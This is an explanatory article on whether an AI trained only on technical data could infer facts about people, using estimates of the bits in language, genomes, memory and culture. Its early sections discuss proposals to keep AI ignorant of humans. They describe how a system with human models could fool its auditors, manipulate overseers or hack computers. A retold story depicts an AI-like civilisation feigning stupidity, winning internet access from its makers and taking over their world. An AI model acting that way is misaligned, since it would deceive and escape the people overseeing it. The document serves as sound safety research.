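# Information-theoretic limits on inferring facts about humanity from technical data

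## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

Information theory is the mathematical study of how much an observer can learn about one thing by seeing another. It sets limits on what any reasoner, however clever, can infer from a given body of data. In AI safety, those limits bear on whether an AI system that had seen only technical data could work out what human beings are like. Technical data means source code, compiled programs, scientific measurements, mathematics and engineering designs, as opposed to writing about people. The system would have to infer contingent facts about humanity, which are facts about human minds, languages or institutions that could have been otherwise under the same laws of physics. For example, most people count in tens, English speakers put the verb before its object, and some courts use juries.

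The question comes from suggestions by several researchers to build AI systems that never learn about people. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes one version, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for examining what a model computes internally) to check that its computations involved nothing else. Such a system might do very valuable work, on protein folding for instance, and without complex models of human behaviour it should be much worse at tricking people. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a similar system: an AI that understands material objects and technology very well, but which its designers have kept from modelling minds except in a few permitted ways.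 More recently, *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that can only design engineering devices, such as computer programs, and supply a theory of each one. Even the Engineer AI needs some common ground with its user, because the two have to discuss what the device is for.

### Why keep an AI ignorant of people?

Hubinger refers readers to Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for the full argument. A human model is, roughly, whatever an AI system has learned that lets it predict human preferences, judgements or behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a very capable system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its operators run it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and read the resulting designs. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Should the operators build the network?

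Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends heavily on whether the system has human models. If it does, it can win approval with either a good design or a bad one that looks good to the people checking, who have only their own judgement to tell the two apart. If the system knows about transit but little about its checkers, their approval is better evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a system with human models to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, whose rising score becomes a worse measure of how well they know the subject. They want the audit to be independent of the thing it audits. Keeping the system ignorant of its checkers would not fully achieve this, because people who keep rejecting designs and debugging the system until they like the results are also selecting, over many rounds, for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant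 judge this slower pressure to be weaker.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main worry is manipulation. A good psychological model predicts the mistakes people will make and the loopholes they will miss. This makes it easier for an AI system to hack into a supposedly secure computer, hide its activity, or persuade an overseer (a person who checks the system's outputs and decides whether to accept them). They treat this as a risk from bugs. A system that models people accurately is close in design to one that uses the model against them, so a modest error in construction could be enough to turn one into the other. In their toy example, a programmer gets the plus or minus sign of the system's objective wrong. This mistake would be a nuisance in a system that solves puzzles, but it might make a system built around human preferences pursue whatever people least want.

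All of this assumes that the ignorance can last, but Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks that seem unrelated to people leak at least a little about the human motives behind them. A transit network exists for people to ride, so anyone who specifies the task describes people in the process. Even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever set them. Kumar and Garrabrant do not estimate how much information leaks. Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, has the same concern about a system that might learn to predict what a person would say when it should be answering honestly. He points out that human artifacts show something of how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He allows that moderate leakage might be fine, but he dislikes any method whose safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an ever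 more sophisticated learner. He likens this to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a computer by hoping that attackers never find out how it works.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised a different objection in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah agreed that a system with human models is closer to manipulating people, and he was happy to see AI steered towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he objected that overseeing how a system reasons might make it much safer, and a system that has to satisfy its overseers will learn about them. Feedback on results alone can contain almost no human information, since a proof is either valid or not. Feedback on reasoning contains more, because nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is independent of people.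 Garrabrant brought up much of this himself, and Shah said he had not appreciated it before they talked. Shah then guessed that overseeing the reasoning of a physics system might multiply its human information by ten (a number he admitted to making up), while for a marketing system the increase might be about 1%. If that is even roughly right, oversight proportionally adds the most human information to the systems that had the least.

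Shah also mostly accepted that the protection would hold for a system somewhat smarter than people, but doubted that it would hold for a far more capable one. If such a system had goals, it would have reason to acquire resources and therefore to study the outside world, including people, and it might learn about them very fast. A sceptical comment beneath the Arbital entry argues that if an AI is nearly under control but becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people, something is probably wrong with it that will show up in another way. Hubinger adds two drawbacks. A model confined to technical subjects could still build other models that are not confined, and it could not help with research on aligning AI to human wishes, which requires thinking about humans. These are reasons to doubt that keeping an AI ignorant of people is worthwhile. Whether it is possible is a separate question,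 which people were already debating a decade earlier.

### The alien message and the leakproof world

The best-known statement of the doubt is *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story with an essay inside it. It imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on the present scale and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always up or down by a factor of exactly 256, and timed so that the regular beat is visible only from Earth. People read the brightenings and dimmings as binary digits. The digits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats from the 16,385th digit on, as it would if the groups were arranged in rows of 512. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when Earth has received 256 rows, which is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 digits, or half a megabyte.

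Physicists and cryptographers then have ten years to think, and two theories survive. The first is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The second is that it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change by a fixed rule. Teachers show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well their models predict the other 224, to guard against theories fitted after the fact. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 digits are enough to settle on the first theory, because they show that the objects have moved slightly. The grids are frames of a film. The third frame, another ten years later, gives information about accelerations and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as predicted.

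The humans learn about the senders' psychology much later. After millennia of frames, they see some of the objects put out tentacles, push other objects around and make signs, and they realize that the senders, who seem not very bright, are trying to teach them the word "rock". Evolutionary psychologists work out how such creatures might have evolved and how to persuade them. Meanwhile humanity, having concluded that its own universe is a simulation on the senders' computer, pretends to be stupid. Eventually the senders provide a way to reply. The humans talk them into granting internet access, break into their networks, and have tiny machines built in their world. All of this takes three days by the senders' clocks. The humans stand in for an AI and the senders for its makers.

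In the story, the characters first work out a good though incomplete physics from seven frames, about 29 million bits. They learn the makers' psychology later, from a far longer film in which the makers appear in person and do their best to be understood. At one frame a decade, a thousand years of that film would come to about 420 million bits. An AI trained on technical data would have no such film. And since the story is fiction, its characters' easy success is no evidence that anyone could do the same.

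The story does support a point about bounds. Yudkowsky accepts that finite data permit only finite inference: a further bit can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability, and it carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. He objects when people go from "there is a bound" to "the bound must be near the performance I am used to". He notes that a supernova's power output is also bounded, yet a flame-retardant suit would not protect anyone from it. Einstein's achievements show how much he extracted from the data, which may have held vastly more. Others dispute Yudkowsky's own illustration, in which a superintelligence considers general relativity after three frames of a falling apple. Their objection leaves intact the modest point that poor human performance does not show that the bound is low, though the story also does not establish that the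 bound is high for any particular data and question.

The philosopher David Chalmers reached the same worry by thinking about how to build the box. He presented the idea in a talk in October 2009, according to the blog report *the leakproof singularity* (2009), and set it out at length in *The singularity* (2010). He suggests developing advanced AI inside simulated worlds from which no information can leak out, and argues that none must leak in either. A system far beyond human intelligence that had access to human texts could easily model much of human psychology, and could then behave in whatever way would lead its observers to release it. So there should be no texts and no conversation. Even then, the system could make inferences about the people who designed its world from the design itself. Chalmers advises minimizing quirks of design and any hint that the world has designers, but he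 expects that a powerful enough system might find hints its makers had missed. He concludes that a leakproof world is unattainable for a superintelligence but worth approximating for earlier, weaker systems. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives similar advice, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* summarizes as saying that developers can restrict an AI's information, though a strong AI may infer much from little.

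### How to count what the data give away

Chalmers's quirks of design and Kumar and Garrabrant's puzzles leak information about humanity in the same way, but none of these writers measured how much. Measuring it requires a few terms from probability and information theory, and one toy problem can illustrate most of them.

Suppose a reasoner knows that some distant species builds machines and counts in either tens or eights, and finds the two equally likely. Its prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before seeing the data, is one half for each. A bit is the information in an answer that rules out half of the probability, so a reliable answer to "tens or eights?" carries one bit. The reasoner then sees a parts catalogue in which the bolt lengths come in multiples of ten. If nine catalogues in ten follow the species' counting system, one in ten might follow the other system for some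 practical reason, much as human engineers count in tens but size computer memory in powers of two. Using Bayes' rule, the reasoner multiplies each prior probability by the chance of seeing this catalogue if that hypothesis were true, which gives 0.45 for tens and 0.05 for eights. It then rescales these results to add up to one, which gives its revised probabilities, called the posterior, of 0.9 for tens and 0.1 for eights.

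Entropy measures how uncertain the reasoner is, as the average number of bits that the true answer would carry. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the hypotheses and p is the probability of each. At even odds the entropy is 1 bit. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.47 bits, since the answer would probably come as no surprise. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

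I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is the counting system, Y is the catalogue, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once the reasoner has seen Y. The catalogue supplies 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. By contrast, the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's is the same for both species, so it has zero mutual information with how they count. (The numerals in which somebody writes the ratio down are another story.)

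A comment under Christiano's post reveals a problem with applying this to humanity. Mutual information requires a quantity that could have taken several values, but there is only one humanity, and nobody can repeatedly train an AI in worlds where people turned out differently. One workaround is to take the range of possible humanities from the reasoner's prior, but then every count of bits depends on what the reasoner initially thought possible. Donald Hobson, a participant in the discussion that Bensinger published, proposed a sensible refinement, which is to count only what the data reveal about people beyond what physics and other background facts already reveal.

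The number of bits a fact requires depends on whether the reasoner must write it out in full or pick it from a set of hypotheses already under consideration. Writing it out takes its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a tiny description length because a one-line program prints them, while the results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have one close to a million bits. Picking out the true hypothesis takes only log₂(1/p) bits, where p is its prior probability. A novel may take about a million bits to write out, but someone who knows it is one of 1,024 equally likely books on a shelf needs only ten bits to identify it.

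The last term is the ideal inferrer, a reasoner with unlimited computing power that updates its beliefs perfectly on the evidence it is given. If it is given the product of two enormous prime numbers, it knows the primes at once because the product determines them, while a real computer might search for years. But it can do no better than anyone else at guessing how a coin landed in a sealed room. No real AI system is an ideal inferrer, but if an ideal inferrer can't settle a question from the data, no real system can settle it from the same data either.

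The question about technical data then becomes whether the data supply as many bits as the inferrer needs. The number of bits needed to identify the facts about humanity under the inferrer's prior is, on average, the entropy of those facts. The data supply a number of bits equal to their mutual information with the facts. If that is too few, even an ideal inferrer stays uncertain however long it computes. If it equals the number needed, the data settle the facts, and a real system can miss them only because it lacks computing power or a good method. File size determines neither number. In the toy problem, the inferrer needs one bit and the first catalogue supplies 0.53. A thousand more catalogues that only copy its bolt lengths would add nothing, while a drawing of a single telephone keypad, with a key for each numeral, might supply nearly all the rest.

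## How many bits would describe human psychology, a language and a culture?

Estimates of the information in a human mind range from tens of thousands of bits to hundreds of trillions, mainly because researchers have counted different things. Some count storage capacity, the bits a genome or a brain could hold if every part could vary freely. Some try to estimate a description length, the bits needed to write the thing out in full. Others measure a learned difference, the drop in a learner's uncertainty between a starting point and a later state. A learned difference leaves out everything the learner had at the start, which matters a good deal here because the usual learner is a human child and the reasoner in question is a machine that has seen only technical data.

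### A language

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated that the average adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits about how the language works. That is roughly three of the half-megabyte frames in Yudkowsky's story of the alien message. It is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that tries only to get the order of magnitude right. For each part of the language, they work out how uncertain a learner with no strong expectations would be at the outset, and subtract the uncertainty that remains in an adult:

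ΔH = H(R) − H(R | D)

Here R is what the learner has to get right, such as the sound of a word, and D is the speech the learner has heard. Averaging ΔH over everything a learner might have heard would give the mutual information between the speech and the language.

The sounds of a language take very few bits to describe. A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes one word from another, as p and b do. One cue that separates p from b is when the voice starts relative to the release of the lips. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that a newborn treats every timing between −200 and 200 milliseconds as equally likely, while an adult expects a bell curve around the right value. Learning that curve takes 3 bits for voiceless sounds like p and 5 bits for voiced sounds like b. Learning the two resonant frequencies that identify a vowel takes 15 bits. Allowing 15 bits for each of 50 phonemes gives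 a total of 750 bits.

A learner must also know the form of each word, meaning which phonemes occur in which order. Mollica and Piantadosi assume a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. If a learner knew only how common each phoneme was, an average word would take 43 bits to specify. Because English words follow patterns, a model that predicts each phoneme from the three before it reduces this to 16 bits. The figure was still falling as the models improved, so they guess 10 bits a word, or 400,000 bits for the vocabulary.

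People also know roughly how common words are. In an online experiment, 251 participants judged which of two words was more frequent and were right 76.6% of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi calculate that people would score about this well if they sorted words into four levels of frequency. Four levels take 2 bits a word, which adds 80,000 bits.

For syntax, Mollica and Piantadosi count the ways of grouping the words of a sentence into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A sentence of three words has two groupings. "Bill met John" joins the last two words first, while "Jill's sister cried" joins the first two, so knowing the right grouping is worth one bit. A sentence of 11 words has 16,796 groupings, worth 14 bits. They add up the bits for 111 textbook sentences that linguists had collected to cover the interesting structures of English, and get 697. That is enough to single out one system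 from about 10²¹⁰. But a grouping doesn't show which noun is the subject or which words agree with each other, so the total leaves out much of what a linguist would call grammar.

Word meanings make up the other 12 million bits, or 96% of the total. Researchers have no accepted theory of what a meaning is, so Mollica and Piantadosi treat each meaning as a region in a space of several hundred dimensions. Learning the word "accordion" narrows its possible meaning from a broad region with a spread of R to a small one with a spread of r, though the learner may still be unsure whether a concertina counts. The number of bits gained in each dimension depends on the ratio of R to r. To estimate this ratio, Mollica and Piantadosi took 10,000 nouns from WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and compared each noun's distance from remote words with its distance from near neighbours.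 Most of the results fell between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension. They settled on 1 bit in each of 300 dimensions, or 300 bits a word. For their upper bound they used 2 bits in each of 500 dimensions, which gives 40 million bits in all.

Mollica and Piantadosi make a slip in this calculation. The entropy of a bell curve with standard deviation σ is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). They use this formula correctly for speech sounds but omit the square on σ in their N-dimensional version. As a result, their gain is (N/2) log₂(R/r), half the correct value of N log₂(R/r). With the square restored, the same distances give 1 to 4 bits per dimension, and the best guess for word meanings rises to about 24 million bits. The correction hardly matters because the estimate's upper bound is already 70 times its lower bound.

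The lower bound comes from a different argument. Suppose, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor held, that children are born with all the concepts and need only learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000! (40,000 × 39,999 × ... × 1) ways to pair 40,000 words with 40,000 concepts, so identifying the correct pairing takes 553,809 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. The first correct word-concept pair a child learns provides about 15 of those bits.

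*How much information is in a language?*, a blog post about the paper, rejects both methods. It argues that the pairing argument counts only the bits for the labels. Many meanings would not exist without language, so a child learning those words has no existing idea to attach them to, although a child may well have the idea of water or red before the word. The post also objects that the second method's total omits the bits needed to specify the 300 dimensions, and it expresses doubt that everything a language can express fits into one such space.

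The first objection matters little, because Mollica and Piantadosi offer their figure only as a lower bound. The missing dimensions are more serious for the question about technical data. A child arguably gets many of them just by having a human body and growing up among other people. A reasoner that had seen only code and engineering drawings would have to discover that embarrassment and promises exist before it could relate any word to them. Mollica and Piantadosi also assume that the child already has human hearing and already looks for words and phrases. They leave out several kinds of knowledge that they had no good way to count, including the conventions of conversation, intonation, and which words are likely to follow which. So 12.5 million bits is probably too low for an outsider, though nobody can say by how much.

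On these figures, the phonemes and syntax of English together take about 1,450 bits, less than the meanings of five words. If technical data supplied a few thousand well-chosen bits about a language, they might determine a fair amount of its structure but leave nearly all of its vocabulary unknown.

### The innate part of human psychology

A child's head start comes largely from the genome, which contains about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds of base, so each takes at most 2 bits to specify, and the whole genome at most 6 billion. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) use this as an upper limit on the information nature contributes to the brain. They call it a vast overestimate because it counts every base as independently controlling some aspect of the brain's wiring, and every possible genome as one that would grow a viable brain.

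Much of the genome may do very little, so one refinement is to count only the parts that matter. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, start from a genome of about 700 megabytes, at least 7% of which is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there tend to reduce an organism's success in surviving and reproducing. Seven per cent of 700 megabytes is 49 megabytes, or about 390 million bits, as much as the text of 80 average English books. Peck and Waxman call this count naive and explain why it is unreliable.

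Their counterexample is the *NK* model, a simulation in which a population starts from a random genome and accumulates beneficial mutations until no single change would help. If each site in the genome acts independently, about three quarters of the sites change, and the final genome is the best possible. If the effect of each site depends on all the others, evolution stops after about ln(3L − 1) beneficial mutations for a genome with L sites, which is only about 17 for 5 million sites. Selection has then altered one site in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is still random. Yet changing any site would now be harmful, so the whole genome counts as being under purifying selection, and the naive method attributes 10 million bits to selection.

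Peck and Waxman want to measure the information that selection creates, which is information about what it takes to survive in a given environment. They show that this information is approximately mutual, meaning that the environment provides about as much information about the organism as the organism does about the environment. A reasoner who knew enough about the environment in which people evolved could therefore predict some of their adaptations. That knowledge would not make frozen accidents, such as the random sites in the *NK* model, any easier to predict, so the reasoner would have to learn these contingent facts from another source. Both adaptations and accidents add to the description length of human nature, but the information created by selection may be the easier part to infer.

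Counting the sites under detectable selection can overestimate or underestimate the information in the human genome. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point out that the regions under detectable selection, less than 15% of the genome, probably hold fewer than 2 bits per base, because many different sequences would do the same job. But regions without detectable selection might together hold a considerable amount, even with only a tiny fraction of a bit per base.

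#### How fast could evolution have written it?

Another way to bound the information in the brain's design is to estimate how quickly natural selection could have added it. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, a postscript to a 1995 paper of the same name, measures in bits how narrowly a species' bodies and behaviour are specified. If half of one species have blue eyes and half have brown, while another species has only blue, the second has one more bit. Halving the spread of body weights also adds a bit. Selection adds bits by removing some of the offspring. Worden argues that if each pair of parents has N offspring, the long-run gain is at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 2 bits for eight. The brain must share this gain with everything else that selection improves, from the immune system to the legs, so Worden expects it to get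 less than 1 bit per generation.

In practice the rate might be much lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and gives its owners 20% more offspring. Forty bits are far too many to arise by chance all at once, so the organ evolves in ten steps of 4 bits, each worth a 2% advantage. Each step takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population. The whole organ therefore takes about 1,300 generations, and the species gains about 0.03 bits per generation.

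Animals have had complex brains for more than 500 million years, which Worden estimates at 100 million generations. At an illustrative tenth of a bit per generation, this gives about 10 million bits as an approximate ceiling on the design of any animal's brain, slightly less than Mollica and Piantadosi's figure for English. The human brain has enlarged rapidly for only about 2 million years, under 1% of that time. Worden concludes that the design information peculiar to human brains, compared with those of other primates, is at most a few per cent of the total. Worden's *The evolution of language by sexual selection* (2022) puts it at perhaps 0.4%, and says the limit allows only a few kilobytes of new brain design since the dawn of language. At 25 years a generation, 2 million years is 80,000 generations, so a limit of 1 bit per generation gives 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. (Worden's postscript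 equates 2 million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each generation 200 years long.)

If that is right, describing how human brains differ from ape brains takes far fewer bits than describing how one vocabulary differs from another. But those bits describe only the difference, so someone would need to know the ape brain first to use them.

Worden also uses the limit to argue against a 2014 theory by Noam Chomsky and several co-authors, in which the core of grammar arose in a single rapid event within the last 200,000 years. Worden supposes that this took 24 bits of new design and that the population was about 2¹³, or 8,000 people. The chance that anyone got all 24 bits right at once is then 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹¹, about one in 2,000. Worden dismisses the theory on these grounds, but one in 2,000 is far above Worden's one-in-a-billion threshold for safe dismissal, and many generations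 would each have had a chance.

A more serious criticism of the limit itself came from the physicist David MacKay, who in 1999 simulated a sexually reproducing population and found that it could gain about √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, this means 10,000 bits per generation instead of one. Worden replies that MacKay assumed fitness to be a simple sum of contributions from separate sites, whereas in real organisms a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes fails. Worden admits that the 1995 derivation was not a rigorous proof, but maintains that the limit stands.

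Hledík and colleagues have since proved a general bound, and it is much looser than Worden's. The gain per generation is at most

k × N × C

where N is now the size of the population and C measures how much fitness varies within it. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The early limits had no factor of N. Hledík and colleagues trace the difference to the strength of selection. To make certain that a single new gene takes over, selection can allow only its carriers to reproduce, but most of that effort goes into how fast the gene spreads, and the yield is only one bit per unit of C. Weak selection slightly improves the odds of a great many genes, and can yield up to N bits for the same cost. In one of their simulations, selection acted on a trait that depended on 1,000 sites. It gave each site less than a tenth of a bit, but shifted the trait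 as a whole by 88 bits. Genetic studies have found that many real traits depend on large numbers of sites with small effects, so this case is a common one.

Hledík and colleagues illustrate the bound with an effective population of 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03. It then allows 600 bits per generation, so about a million generations could accumulate 600 million bits, a tenth of the maximum for the human genome. They think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably undid earlier adaptation. With the same settings, the bound allows 48 million bits over the 80,000 generations of rapid brain growth, 600 times Worden's ceiling. That figure covers the whole organism, so the brain's share would be smaller. Worden's 80,000 bits is not an upper limit, though it may still be a reasonable guess at the actual amount.

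Yudkowsky once tried to show that human DNA contains at most 25 megabytes, or 200 million bits, of meaningful information. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, computer simulations contradicted his calculation, but this does not show that the true figure is higher than 25 megabytes. The dispute over speed limits on evolution also concerns only upper limits, and nobody in it has measured how much design information a human brain contains.

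#### A short recipe for a large brain

Even the highest estimate of the genome's information content is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. *Lost in translation* compares the genome's 6 billion bits with about 100 trillion for the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), counting only one bit per synapse. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. *Lost in translation* infers from it that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone.

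Zheng and Meister give a reason a small genome can specify a great deal that people share. The human retina has many millions of nerve cells but only about 100 types. Cells of one type spread evenly across the retina and connect by the same rules, so changing a single gene can alter the wiring in thousands of places. The genome encodes rules for growing the brain rather than a list of its connections. A few billion bits can therefore produce a brain with 100 trillion connections, just as a one-line program can print a million alternating digits.

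The two points are compatible. Genes and a common environment supply the repeated rules, while individual experience and chance supply much of the detail. Facts about humanity in general are facts about what people share, so their description length depends on genes and the common features of human upbringing, and has little to do with the number of synapses.

But only an ideal inferrer could fully use such a short description. Given the genome, a starting cell and the laws of physics, it could in principle compute how the brain would develop and then how the person would behave. A real system with the same data would have to run an enormous simulation, and would probably do better with a longer description in terms of fears, habits and friendships.

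### What a person remembers

People also differ from newborns in everything they have learned besides language. Mollica and Piantadosi describe the best-known attempt to measure this knowledge, published by the psychologist Thomas Landauer in 1986. Landauer estimated how much people remember from their performance on memory tests. One method treats the memory of each picture a person can recognize as a random code and calculates how long the code must be to produce the person's accuracy, which comes to 10 to 14 bits per picture. In another, Landauer used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sound of each. All the methods gave estimates of about a billion bits for a person's whole memory. On that scale, knowledge of English is about 1% of what an adult remembers.

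Landauer replied to a published critique of the estimate, and later experiments have supported at least the figure for pictures. In a large 2008 study of visual memory, Brady and colleagues estimated 13.8 bits per item, close to the top of Landauer's range. However, one kind of test is limited evidence about a lifetime's memory, and the brain may not store information in a random code, as the calculation assumes.

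Zheng and Meister approach the same quantity through the rate at which people take in information. They estimate this rate at about 10 bits per second when people have to act on the information or remember it. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries only about 1 bit because English is so predictable. A memory champion memorized the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in about 30 billion bits. This is an upper limit on what anyone could learn, and it is about 30 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits.

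The ceiling could be higher. Zheng and Meister's survey of human performance lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, which would raise the ceiling to around 100 billion bits. A critic could also object that people absorb much more than they can report. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which kittens were raised among vertical stripes and their visual systems reorganized to match. The kittens had learned that edges fall within a 40-degree range instead of the full 180 degrees, which amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example works for visual statistics, but it does not rule out other kinds of unconscious learning, such as picking up how people in one's town behave.

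All of this is small compared with the brain's storage capacity. Zheng and Meister multiply 100 trillion synapses by 5 bits for the strength of each and get 500 trillion bits. *Evolution of the human brain* gives a lower figure, 1.25 trillion bytes, or 10 trillion bits. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain can store about 10,000 times as much as it ever needs to represent. If so, its capacity greatly overstates how much there is to know about a person.

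### From one memory to a culture

The information in a culture is harder to measure than the information in one person's memory, because it is spread across many people and documents that repeat one another. Multiplying Landauer's figure for one person's memory by 8 billion people would give 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, but most of that total would be the same languages, songs and road signs counted repeatedly, along with private memories that are not facts about a culture.

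Written text is easier to measure, because compression gives an upper limit on its description length. If a program can restore a text exactly from a smaller file, the file and the program together are a complete description of the text. English prose has about 1 bit of information per character, and computers normally use 8 bits to store each one, so an ideal compressor should reduce a billion characters of an encyclopedia to about a billion bits. This happens to equal Landauer's figure for one person's memory. At Peck and Waxman's rate of 80 books to 49 megabytes, a book has about 600,000 characters and therefore about 600,000 bits of information. A million books would have about 600 billion bits, or fewer if their contents overlap.

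A trained language model provides another upper limit. All its information about a culture must be stored in its parameters, so a 100-gigabyte model can hold at most 800 billion bits of it. The true amount could be far smaller, because training may not use the space efficiently and much of what the model stores has nothing to do with that culture.

Institutions are also partly set out in text. Suppose a country's statutes run to 10 million words. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, they would take 50 million bits, four times Mollica and Piantadosi's figure for English. But statutes contain little about what a judge will regard as reasonable or which rules the police ignore, so they don't fully describe how the institutions run. They are also much more detailed than most questions about institutions require. Whether a country's courts use juries is a yes-or-no question whose answer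 carries at most 1 bit, while the rules for selecting a jury might take thousands.

### The figures side by side

The table lists the main estimates from smallest to largest. The estimates for evolved brain design, the statutes and the million books come from applying published rates or formulas to new cases.

| What is counted | Bits | Kind of figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes and syntax of English | 1,450 (range 500–2,900) | Learned difference | Mollica and Piantadosi |
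| Human brain design from the last 2 million years | At most 80,000, or at most 48 million for the whole organism | Ceiling on evolved difference | Limits from Worden and Hledík and colleagues |
| Design of any animal brain | At most about 10 million, if the speed limit holds | Ceiling on evolved difference | Worden |
| All that an adult knows of English | 12.5 million (range 0.8–41 million) | Learned difference | Mollica and Piantadosi |
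| 10 million words of statute | About 50 million | Description length, for a reader of English | 1 bit per character |
| Genome under purifying selection | 390 million or more, by a naive count | Storage | Peck and Waxman |
| One person's memory | About 1 billion | Learned difference | Landauer, as described by Mollica and Piantadosi |
| Whole genome | 5.6–6 billion | Storage | Peck and Waxman; Zheng and Meister |
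| A lifetime's intake | At most 30 billion, or about 100 billion at reading speed | Ceiling on learned difference | Zheng and Meister |
| A million English books | At most about 600 billion | Description length, for a reader of English | 1 bit per character |
| Synapses of one brain | 10–500 trillion | Storage | *Evolution of the human brain*; Zheng and Meister |

It would be a mistake to add these up to get the size of humanity. Many of the rows overlap. A person's knowledge of English is part of that person's memory, and the synapses hold both. The rule for combining two quantities without counting anything twice is

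H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X)

so the second must enter as the uncertainty that remains once the first is known. English and the million books happen to satisfy this rule fairly well. The rate of 1 bit per character already assumes a reader who knows English, so the cost of the language can go on top, and next to 600 billion bits it makes almost no difference. The genome and the synapses do not satisfy it, because the genome has already determined much of how the synapses are arranged.

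The starting points differ too. Worden's 80,000 bits begin from an ape's brain, Mollica and Piantadosi's 12.5 million from a human newborn's, and the million books from an adult reader's. Someone who already has the starting point can use these figures as they stand, but a reasoner that has seen only technical data also needs the bits that describe the ape, the newborn and the reader. The most secure upper limit on the inherited part of those extra bits is the 6 billion bits of the whole genome, and even this leaves out the information in the starting cell.

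Most of these figures are also for a complete description, including every idiom and every clause of a statute. A reasoner that only had to choose among a few candidates it already had would need far fewer bits.

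## Can a fact be cheaper to pick out than to write down?

A reasoner with a complete catalogue of the world's languages could pick out English with about 13 bits, although writing out what one adult knows of English takes about 12.5 million bits. The 13 bits are the identification cost, the number of bits needed to pick the true hypothesis out of those the reasoner already considers. This number doesn't depend on how complicated each hypothesis is.

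Picking out one of N equally likely candidates takes log₂ N bits. Our World in Data, citing the 2026 edition of the language catalogue Ethnologue, reports over 7,000 living languages, so picking out one takes about 12.8 bits. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so 33 bits are enough to pick out one living person, whose memory might take a billion bits to write out. The European Space Agency's *How many stars are there in the Universe?* estimates that there are between 10²² and 10²⁴ stars. Picking out one takes 73 to 80 bits, while describing it particle by particle would take far more bits than describing a person.

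When candidates aren't equally likely, the more likely ones take fewer bits to pick out. If the reasoner gives English one chance in eight because so many people speak it, picking out English takes 3 bits, while a language with one chance in a million takes about 20. The average number of bits is highest when all the candidates are equally likely, so for 7,000 languages it can't exceed 12.8.

### The cost of the list

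These savings depend on having the list. Someone who learns that the answer is entry 4,812, but has no catalogue, knows nothing about the language. The chain rule for description length shows where the missing bits are:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1)

Here K(x) is the description length of x, and x* is the shortest program that prints x. K(y | x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when x* is already available, and O(1) is an error that stays below a fixed size however long x and y are. Describing two things therefore takes a description of the first plus what must be added to describe the second once the first is known. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* presents this as the counterpart of the rule for combining entropies. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the rule also works with x in place of x*, though the error can then grow with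 the logarithm of the lengths involved.

Let x be the catalogue and y be English. The second term is then about 13 bits. The first would be almost 90 billion bits if the 7,000 languages, at 12.5 million bits each, had nothing in common. It is somewhat smaller because related languages share words and grammar. A program that prints the catalogue and then selects entry 4,812 is also a program that prints English, so the catalogue and the entry number together can't be shorter than the description length of English by more than the fixed error.

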